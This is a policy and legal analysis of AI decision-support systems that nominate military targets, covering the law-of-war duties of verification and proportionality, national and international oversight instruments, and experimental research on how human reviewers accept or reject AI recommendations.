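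The most useful measure of error is the proportion of the system's nominations that are wrong where the army is using it. The supplier of the classifier in the market town could truthfully advertise that it clears 98% of harmless loads, even though more than two-thirds of the people it flags there have no launcher. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers establishing the rate of false nominations to be a precaution in itself, because without it nobody can tell which further checks are worth making. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, he thinks using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol forbids outright.

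**Training data and features.** A commander should also know which features the system has learned to look for. Wolf distinguishes facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is usually an excellent proxy. Reports about Lavender mention much weaker ones, including frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group that contains a known militant. Several weak proxies can together be strong evidence, but war also changes the habits of civilians, who may change address because they have fled their homes.

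Greipl gives the example of a system that identifies threats from the way people walk. If its training data contained few disabled people, it could mistake someone with an unusual gait for a threat, and an officer who also associated an unusual gait with danger might not notice the mistake. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly become less useful once fighting begins, because the enemy changes its behaviour. A commander who knows that a system was trained on pictures from last year's fighting has reason to ask for other evidence.

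A model can process an old record correctly and still nominate a building that has since changed use. The ICRC wants screens to show how current the underlying data are. Woodcock and Dorsey report that a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency described an internal rule requiring staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, and said that many records had gone unreviewed for years. A commander who sees that an entry is ten years old has notice that it may be outdated. If the screen gives no date, a reasonable commander who has time would ask for one, particularly after the strike on the school in Minab, which US investigators reportedly traced to outdated intelligence.

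Few commanders could gather all this themselves, but they may generally rely on their staff and the army's testers unless something suggests that those people are wrong. The ICRC recommends specific training for every user and a record of what the tests did not cover. These are not treaty rules, but an army that ignored them would find it harder to show that its officers' trust was reasonable. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes a similar position. It interprets "appropriate care", a phrase in an American-led political declaration, to mean that commanders should make a conscious decision about each use, informed by the system's function, their own training, the target and its surroundings, and IHL.

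Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the standard will weaken. If every army approves hundreds of nominations a day, a quick glance may come to seem reasonable for a commander. Any test based on professional judgement carries this real danger. But common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, and a court could still find that a whole profession had become careless if a case reached it.

### Does the duty to verify the target extend to the system?

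Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". It doesn't mention the tools they use, but Wolf argues that the duty extends to every stage at which an error could lead to an attack on a civilian. Someone first decides which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, how to sort individuals into those classes, and which features to use. The system and its operators then do the sorting. If they don't know where the target is, they also have to find the right person or building.

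He gives the example of a factory that lawyers have carefully confirmed is a military objective. To protect the pilots, a commander orders them to attack from so high that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories, and they bomb the wrong one. The lawyers' work would be worthless if the duty to verify ended with it. NATO made a similar error in 1999, when its aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a different building.

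In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele argues that commanders must critically assess the reliability of the AI systems that shape their intelligence. She says that having a person make the final decision isn't enough if an opaque or poorly tested system has filtered what that person sees. In support, she cites a report to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing, which says that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and make sure their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

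The argument is persuasive because nobody can verify anything with an instrument they have no reason to trust. The argument doesn't require commanders to treat AI as worse than the alternatives. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for an AI system to produce more false nominations than human analysts. If it produced fewer, his reasoning would support using it.

The usual reply is that the duty covers only what is feasible. Lawyers generally read "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. If the lorry is parked in a yard overnight, an analyst has time to check older pictures, ask for another drone pass and wait for daylight, so the law can require those checks. If the lorry seems to be raising a missile towards a town, the officer may have only a minute, and the same checks can be impossible.

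Wolf goes further and treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. He considers a slower, more complex classifier that halves the number of false nominations. If the existing system gets 20% of nominations wrong, the change would remove 100 errors from every 1,000 nominations. If it gets 1% wrong, the change would remove only five, and the army might have a better case for refusing the delay. Commanders face a similar choice when they set the score a person needs to be nominated. In another of Wolf's examples, a strict threshold produces a list that is 99% correct but misses half of the real targets, while a looser one finds more fighters but also lists more civilians.

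Wolf's test gives armies a reason to measure their errors, but it could also be lenient toward an army that values speed highly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army which deliberately shortens the time for checking can't use the lack of time as an excuse. An article in the law journal JUSTICE similarly suggests that generating targets very quickly may conflict with the duty to exhaust all feasible means of avoiding harm to civilians. This seems right where the army could have waited without losing much, but less convincing where the enemy's actions limit the time for checking, as with the missile about to launch.

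Lack of time is also a much weaker objection to checking the system than to checking a particular target. An army may have only a minute to check the lorry, but it had months or years to find out that its model confuses pipes with rockets. It could have tested the model on farm vehicles, told users about the problem and barred them from relying on the label alone. These precautions were feasible when the army bought the system, and the later emergency doesn't change that. Human Rights Watch even says that an army can't comply with IHL if it fields a system whose behaviour it doesn't sufficiently understand.

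Cross-checking also has to be able to reveal errors. The ICRC wants users to compare a system's output with all other reasonably available intelligence. A second screen that draws on the same old database provides no independent confirmation. According to *+972 Magazine*'s disputed account of Lavender, operators at one stage checked only that a nominated person was male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. That check could remove women from the list, but not wrongly nominated men. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see how the army did everything feasible to verify targets, at least those it planned to attack at home and at a time of its choosing.

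### Why can't software calculate what is "excessive"?

Suppose the lorry really is a launcher, and a strike would probably kill nine civilians in the house next to it. If the launcher's crew is about to fire at a crowded city, a commander could reasonably conclude that the expected harm is not excessive. If the launcher has broken down and is waiting for a tow, nine deaths would be very hard to justify. The death toll is the same in both cases, so no fixed number can determine when harm becomes excessive.

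Software can help with parts of the assessment by estimating how many people are in the house, how far a bomb's fragments will travel and what a smaller bomb would do. The ICRC notes that some armed forces already compute expected civilian casualties and that commanders use the result as one source of information. These estimates often leave out harm that is hard to model, such as secondary explosions or illness after a strike cuts off a town's water.

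Even with a perfect estimate, a program would need a rule for weighing civilian lives against military advantage to conclude that an attack is proportionate, and no such rule has been agreed. If engineers built one into the program, they would be making part of the commander's legal judgement months in advance, for a battle they couldn't foresee. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and tells them to use common sense and good faith.

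Numerical estimates of harm are still worth recording, even though the final comparison of harm with military advantage isn't a calculation. Two commanders relying on common sense may reach very different conclusions about the same house, and a written estimate at least allows investigators to compare what the attackers expected with what happened. Greipl reports that leading AI scientists and executives expect algorithms to overcome human bias and make the application of law more certain, but she doubts that algorithms would be neutral, because developers' own assumptions go into them.

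For years, American forces used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the figure was reportedly 30. The values were meant to determine who made the decision, not what was lawful. Critics feared that commanders would nonetheless come to treat any number below the limit as acceptable, and the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018. An AI system that displays a casualty estimate in green when it falls below a limit could revive the problem even without a formal policy.

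The options on a screen can also influence a commander's decision. The system might propose three ways to destroy the launcher, with estimates of 12, nine and four civilian deaths. The option with four looks humane beside the others, but the list covers only the aircraft available now. It does not include waiting 40 minutes until the lorry leaves the village, when the estimate would be zero. Woodcock and Dorsey call the way such systems shape the conditions of a decision "choice architecture". They argue that people often verify information and have doubts during the delays that designers try to remove.

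The omission also matters legally, because Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid civilian deaths even when those deaths would not be excessive. Four deaths might not be excessive for a working launcher, but if waiting was practicable and would not have let the launcher escape or fire, the commander was required to wait. A commander therefore has to consider what options are missing from the list before choosing the best one on it.

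### Do weapons reviews cover decision support?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Scholars disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. The ICRC holds that states must review decision support when it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For other systems that inform decisions to use force or detain people, it recommends a review as good practice, at a minimum.

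On the ICRC's reading, a platform that nominates the lorry and pairs it with an aircraft needs a review. States outside the Protocol may not share that reading, although Davit Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, notes that they often conduct similar reviews. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems under its own policy, so whether it reviews the software depends largely on how it classifies it. The disagreement between Palantir officials and General Donahue over whether Maven is a weapons system therefore matters, because if the army accepts the company's description, the software could go without the review required for the missile.

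A useful review would have to cover the people who use a system as well as its software. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider automation bias and the conditions of real fighting, and to repeat the review whenever an army puts a system to a new use or changes its function or effects. By that standard, replacing the language model in Maven could call for a new review even if the interface stayed the same. Khachatryan likewise asks for continual reassessment as software, data and sensors change. But a review covers a system's expected uses in general, so it can't establish whether a particular lorry is a launcher.

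### What can legal advisers do?

States must also have legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. This duty appears in Article 82 and in Rule 141 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The commander remains responsible for deciding whether to strike and may reject the advice.

Some of the adviser's most valuable work takes place before the software produces anything. Someone has to decide whether all members of an organisation are lawful targets, or only those in its armed wing. Wolf finds few concrete signs that states intend to let AI decide this. If lawyers and commanders wrongly treat all members as lawful targets, even a flawless classifier will nominate civilian clerks and cooks. Advisers can also help to write the rules for using a system, including which targets need a second source and how old a record may be.

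Once target nominations start to arrive, a legal adviser depends on the same information as everyone else. An adviser who sees only the label "launcher" and a casualty estimate can say only what the law would allow if both were correct. To give better advice, the adviser has to know enough about the system to ask when someone last checked the record, how often the model wrongly labels something a launcher, and what other evidence there is.

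People can question AI recommendations only as often as time allows. If an army attacked 1,000 targets in a day and had ten lawyers on duty around the clock, each target would get about 14 minutes of one lawyer's attention. Many targets in a planned campaign will have had a legal review before the war, which saves time, but circumstances may have changed since. The ICRC recommends that armies deliberately slow the process at certain points to preserve what soldiers call tactical patience. In the case of the lorry in the yard, the lawyer could advise the commander to wait for daylight.

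## Which rules and policies demand human oversight of decision support?

The law of war does not set how long a lawyer must spend on a target, or how often a system may be wrong before a commander must stop relying on it. Governments have written policies, declarations and resolutions that address human oversight more directly, but few of these bind anyone outside the government that wrote them. The most detailed provisions concern weapons, so an army can argue that they don't cover software that only recommends a target.

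### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is an internal order that everyone in the department has to follow, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Its central requirement is that anyone commanding or operating an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

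The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of judgement suits every context. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* explains why American officials preferred "judgment" to "control". They told the UN weapons talks that the focus on human control was "misplaced", since an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. A pilot could, for example, steer a missile by hand into the wrong house. An officer may also show good judgement without picking out each target, for instance by releasing a well-tested weapon over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing.

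Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to check. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or ask them for more input. The controls must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do by itself. The relevant staff must be able to audit the system's data sources.

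All of this would help the analyst looking at a lorry labelled as a missile launcher, but the directive may not apply to the system on the analyst's screen, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Yet its glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets to an operator who chooses which ones to attack. Much of what the Maven Smart System does would fit that description if Maven is part of a weapon. Palantir officials and General Donahue disagree about whether it is, and the answer affects whether the directive's requirement for human judgement applies to Maven.

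Even if the Pentagon classed Maven as a weapon, Maven would face lighter scrutiny than an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which Just Security roughly equates with those that have a human in the loop, are exempt. A system with a person in the loop therefore avoids the toughest review, which makes sense only if that person reliably stops errors.

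The AI ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 apply to all the department's AI capabilities, so they cover Maven however it is classified. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first principle requires staff to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. Traceability means that relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. An analyst could reasonably take this to include knowing how often the system's nominations are wrong, but the principles leave that to the department to decide.

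*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always adhere closely to the guidelines. The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets. The office can publish its findings and make recommendations, but it can't stop a project.

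### What changed in Washington in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, inferred that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms followed within weeks.

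On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which binds the armed forces and intelligence agencies in all their uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The directive's 2023 wording may therefore no longer be current.

The memorandum calls for AI that is lawful, reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it. It contains very little about targeting. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. The memorandum states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but the obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. A commander's responsibility for a foreign civilian killed in a strike has to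 come from other rules.

The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor from the Biden administration, along with the associated guidance. A framework issued with the Biden memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Trump ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days. That policy could restore the safeguard, but the memorandum does not require it to.

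Commentators disagree about the direction of the change because they use different baselines. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption, compared with Biden's policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" compared with the free hand that Trump at first gave technology companies. For someone reviewing target nominations, the comparison with Biden's policy matters more, because his was the policy with a specific rule about casualty estimates.

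Congress could put firmer requirements into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory duty for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Liang, the bill takes this phrase to require, among other things, that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository.

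Those records would let investigators reconstruct why the lorry was nominated as a target, which a general duty to exercise judgement does not guarantee. But the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work as expected, and the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less substantial and defers more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

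### Britain and NATO

Britain's main policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), applies to AI throughout defence, including decision support. In it, the Ministry of Defence commits to establishing clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defining how people will control them throughout their life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it also requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or setting the system's limits in advance. A 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, turns these principles into instructions for the ministry's staff. Outsiders cannot enforce these obligations, which are internal to the ministry.

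The British army is meanwhile trying to make targeting much faster. In 2025 it tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. Human Rights Watch reports that the project was presented as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. That failure also weakens the policy on human involvement, because if the ministry doesn't know how many civilians its attacks kill, it can't tell whether the people in charge of the software are preventing mistakes.

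In 2021, NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They cover AI applications in general, so they apply to decision support. Allies commit to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. The principles are political commitments. NATO has a review board to help put them into practice, but each government answers for its own forces.

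Allies can share a target list while working under differently worded policies. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording used by Australia's partners and finds that their policies rest on the same law. It then drafts five sets of procedures for individual units, because official doctrine doesn't yet include any. A corporal checking a label needs that kind of detail, because terms such as "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" don't specify when to ask for a second source.

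### The "appropriate care" standard

The United States also launched the international Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it clearly covers decision support. Its definition of AI includes machines that make predictions and recommendations, and it applies to "military AI capabilities", of which weapons are one example.

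Endorsing states should ensure that relevant personnel "exercise appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use these systems. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09 and is not a term in the law of war or international criminal law. *Moving toward Best Practices* points out that the declaration mentions neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate human judgment", the two formulas governments had argued over for years. Leaving both out made it easier to attract signatures.

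Two related commitments make the standard more specific. Developers should use methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is unusual in naming automation bias and in recognising that a person who is present and authorised can still accept the machine's answer too easily.

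In the lorry case, care would begin long before the strike. The army's developers would record that their model confuses pipes with rockets, and its trainers would show analysts examples. The commander would then decide deliberately whether to rely on the system in a farming district where many lorries carry irrigation pipe. Developers who hid the problem would have failed to take care, even if the commander did everything right.

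The declaration's standard adds to the law mainly by covering the people who build and introduce the system. *Moving toward Best Practices* fairly argues that the standard mirrors what the law and military doctrine already expect of commanders, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. It is less clear how far the standard covers builders who work for a private company, since "relevant personnel" might mean only the state's own staff.

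The standard's weakness is that no outside body decides whether care was appropriate, so an army can treat an afternoon of staff training as sufficient. Canada and Portugal have led a working group on accountability that is meant to develop best practices under the declaration. Human Rights Watch objects to the language of "responsibility" in this and similar texts because it considers the language so imprecise that it could obscure duties states already have. That risk is real if governments cite the declaration in place of the law, but if they use it alongside the law, critics can hold them to its commitment on training and documentation.

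### The United Nations and the two largest military powers

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that the law of war applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. According to Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, it also calls for safeguards to keep human judgement and control at the centre of military decisions. The resolution covers decision support because it isn't limited to weapons. But it is a recommendation to states, and no inspector checks whether they follow it.

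A later resolution, 80/58, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where governments, companies and campaigners could discuss military AI but would not negotiate obligations. Human Rights Watch prepared a briefing for the exchanges that covered decision support but not autonomous weapons. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states had ensured, among other things, that systems work at a speed and scale within their users' mental capacities.

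Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone further. A group of governmental experts has met for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

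The agreement is about autonomous weapons, so it probably won't cover Maven or Lavender. Blanchard and Bruun explained in 2025 that the expert group's mandate limited it to technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The group's draft language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" could still influence how governments think about decision support, but a country that accepted the text would not be promising anything about software that leaves the choice to a person.

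The United States and China have also spoken in very broad terms about human control. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

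If the leaders meant what Bessent described, the commitment covers decision support, because it concerns decisions rather than weapons. It would also be very easy to keep, since an officer who approves a strike with three clicks is involved in the decision. Neither government has explained what involvement requires or how the other could check it.

### Why the EU's AI Act does not apply

The European Union's AI Act sets binding, detailed rules on human oversight, but Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever runs the system, including a private contractor working only for an army. EU legislators excluded these systems because the EU's treaties leave responsibility for national security with each member state, and because they considered public international law a more suitable framework for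 AI used with lethal force.

For civilian use, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or ignore their output. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can waive this for the police and border guards. The Act does not require anyone to confirm the match if an army uses similar software to find someone it intends to kill.

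A system loses the exemption once someone uses it for a civilian purpose. If an army lent its facial recognition software to a police force, that use would have to comply with the Act. This matters for suppliers that sell the same product to armies and police forces. The exemption also doesn't stop governments from writing the Act's oversight rules into their defence contracts.

### The instruments compared

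| Instrument | Legal force | Coverage | Duty on the human | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Binding within the Pentagon | Weapons; decision support only if part of one | Appropriate judgement and care over the use of force | Pentagon testers; senior officials for most autonomous weapons |
| US defence AI principles (2020) | Internal policy | All Pentagon AI | Judgement, care and an appropriate understanding | The Pentagon; Congress's watchdog can report |
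| NSPM-11 (2026) | Binding on US security agencies | All national security AI | Keep systems lawful and controllable | Agency heads and the White House |
| Senate defence bill (2026 draft) | None unless enacted | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Judgement, supervision and ability to intervene | Pentagon testing office |
| British defence AI policy (2022, 2024) | Binding within the ministry | All defence AI | Clear responsibility and defined means of control | The ministry itself |
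| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | All AI applications | Judgement, care and clear responsibility | Each ally, with help from a NATO board |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Non-binding | All military AI | Appropriate care; training against automation bias | Each endorsing state |
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Recommendation | All military AI | Preserve human judgement and control | Nobody |
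| UN exchanges (June 2026) | None; discussion only | All military AI | None | Nobody |
| Geneva decision (November 2026) | Starts drafting; force of the text undecided | Autonomous weapons | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |
| US and Chinese statements (2026) | Political statements | Unclear; probably includes decision support | Involvement in, or control over, AI decisions | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Excludes exclusively military systems | None for military use | Regulators, for civilian uses only |

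### Does decision support need its own negotiations?

Some governments and campaigners want international rules for decision support, while others think armies should concentrate on applying existing law. Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision support to the weapons talks, create a separate process for it, or leave it to general discussions of military AI.

*Moving toward Best Practices* argues for relying on existing law. After reviewing the legal debate, it concludes that armies can respect the law of war at least as well with AI as with other modern technology, and that the existing rules on the responsibility of commanders and states are enough to preserve accountability. The remaining work is practical and consists of making systems predictable, training their users and maintaining discipline. This approach has the advantage of speed, because commanders already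 have a duty to verify targets and an army can improve its training without waiting for a conference to agree on a definition.

Human Rights Watch agrees that existing law applies but thinks it needs clarification and, in places, new rules. Like Woodcock and Dorsey, it worries that standards will fall, in its case because armies will come to treat a probability as a legal assessment. If each army decides privately how much checking is feasible, outsiders may never be able to identify a breach.

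Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium is too broad. Its phrase "the basis for targeting decisions" could cover a detection that three analysts went on to confirm. The armies that rely most on these systems are unlikely to accept the moratorium, and it could lead to deaths if an army returned to old target lists and missed a change that the software would have detected. The organization's other proposals, including common practices for testing, audits and reviews after an attack, are easier to defend.

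If the weapons talks included decision support, they could draw on more than a decade of debate about how people supervise machines. But the expert group has mostly avoided distinguishing between technologies, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that it could therefore overlook problems specific to AI and its data. The group would also have to choose between covering only the few systems that closely resemble weapons and covering so many that it could discuss none of them properly.

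Leaving decision support out of the new rules could also create a loophole. If the rules strictly limit weapons that attack without further human action, an army could avoid those limits by adding a button for an officer to press, even if the officer had two seconds to decide and no information beyond a label. Stricter limits would make this more attractive. To prevent it, negotiators would need to define human action by what the person can know and refuse, which would require them to address decision support.

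In a separate process, states could examine that question directly and learn from medicine and policing, where people also rely on machine advice. They could also consider human rights law, because targeting software depends on collecting large amounts of personal data. Blanchard and Bruun expect such a process to take time and expertise to set up, and they see a risk of conflicting rules. For example, the Patriot missile system might fall under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode. They find that any of the three options could be justified and recommend that states consider a separate process.

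The best place to start is probably a working group on decision support within the General Assembly's discussions of military AI, which already cover the subject. The weapons experts have only two years and are working on a different subject. Since the basic legal duties already exist, the group could concentrate on what an adequate check involves: whether screens show the age of a record, whether armies measure how many nominations are false, and which decisions they log. Its conclusions wouldn't be binding, but courts and investigators could compare an army's conduct with them, and a commander who had ignored them would find it harder to argue that a quick glance at the label was reasonable.

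## Do people who review AI recommendations catch the errors?

A glance at a label is easier to defend if it catches most errors. In experiments, reviewers stop some wrong recommendations, miss others and reject many good ones, at rates that vary widely between tasks. No army appears to have published the most important figure, the share of wrong nominations that its reviewers stop.

### Why reviewers go wrong

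Automation bias arises partly because checking takes effort, and people have less reason to check a system that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. Screen design can therefore affect how many errors get through, for example by letting an analyst approve a nomination with one click but requiring a written paragraph to reject it.

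The bias produces errors of commission, such as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry only because the system labels it a launcher. It also produces errors of omission, such as when an officer bombs a clinic because the lack of a warning from the system was reassuring.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software may therefore make reviewers less watchful, though it can still be safer overall. In 1,000 nominations, a system that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors and one that is 90% accurate makes 100. If reviewers caught none of the 10 errors but half of the 100, 10 would get through with the more accurate system and 50 with the less accurate one.

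The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Frequent false alarms and mistakes that look obvious encourage it. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, describe earlier research in which people lost trust in an aid that missed easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones. Aversion can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

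Time pressure weakens reviewers' own judgement and so makes them rely more on the machine's output. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the American public whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.7% of the two-second rounds and 14.8% of the ten-second rounds.

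When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate at every speed. Their accuracy fell by 44% in the two-second rounds and 31% in the ten-second rounds, but the system made only two errors at each speed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Over all rounds, people got 65.3% right without help and 78.9% with it, still well below the system's score. They missed some of its errors and overruled it many times when it was right.

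Loss of skill happens more slowly. To catch an error, a reviewer has to do part of the task independently, and an analyst who spends years confirming labels gets little practice at reading an unlabelled image. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides the closest experimental evidence. People who had classified images with help from a biased AI system kept making its characteristic mistakes after the experimenters took it away. They seem to have learned its errors rather than lost skill, which may be worse for oversight, because a reviewer who has absorbed a system's mistakes can't check it independently.

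### Experiments with military tasks and military staff

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experiment randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

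People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

But switching is not always a mistake. On average, participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who follows AI advice than about who misses its errors.

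Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These adjusted rates still leave out rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI.

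Both groups appeared far more prone to rejecting good advice, which cadets did in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate aversion. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what we would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already correct and the participant had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

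Cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser, human or AI, and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests giving users test results can help, at least if they know how to use them. West Point's training may not explain the difference between the groups, because the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and were better at recognising the aircraft to begin with.

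Serving Israeli personnel were also wary of machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 military participants, for which researchers built a replica of a real targeting system. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

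This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a screen recommends. But officers who are reluctant to approve strikes may not be good at spotting the wrong ones. Suppose 10 nominations in 100 are wrong and a wary officer rejects half of the list at random. The officer would prevent about five wrongful attacks, but about a tenth of the strikes that go ahead would still be wrong. The researchers also found that adding explanations to the system reduced aversion. That is an improvement only if officers approve more sound nominations without also approving more bad ones.

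*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people often deferred to random machine advice when they had almost nothing to check it against. The 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

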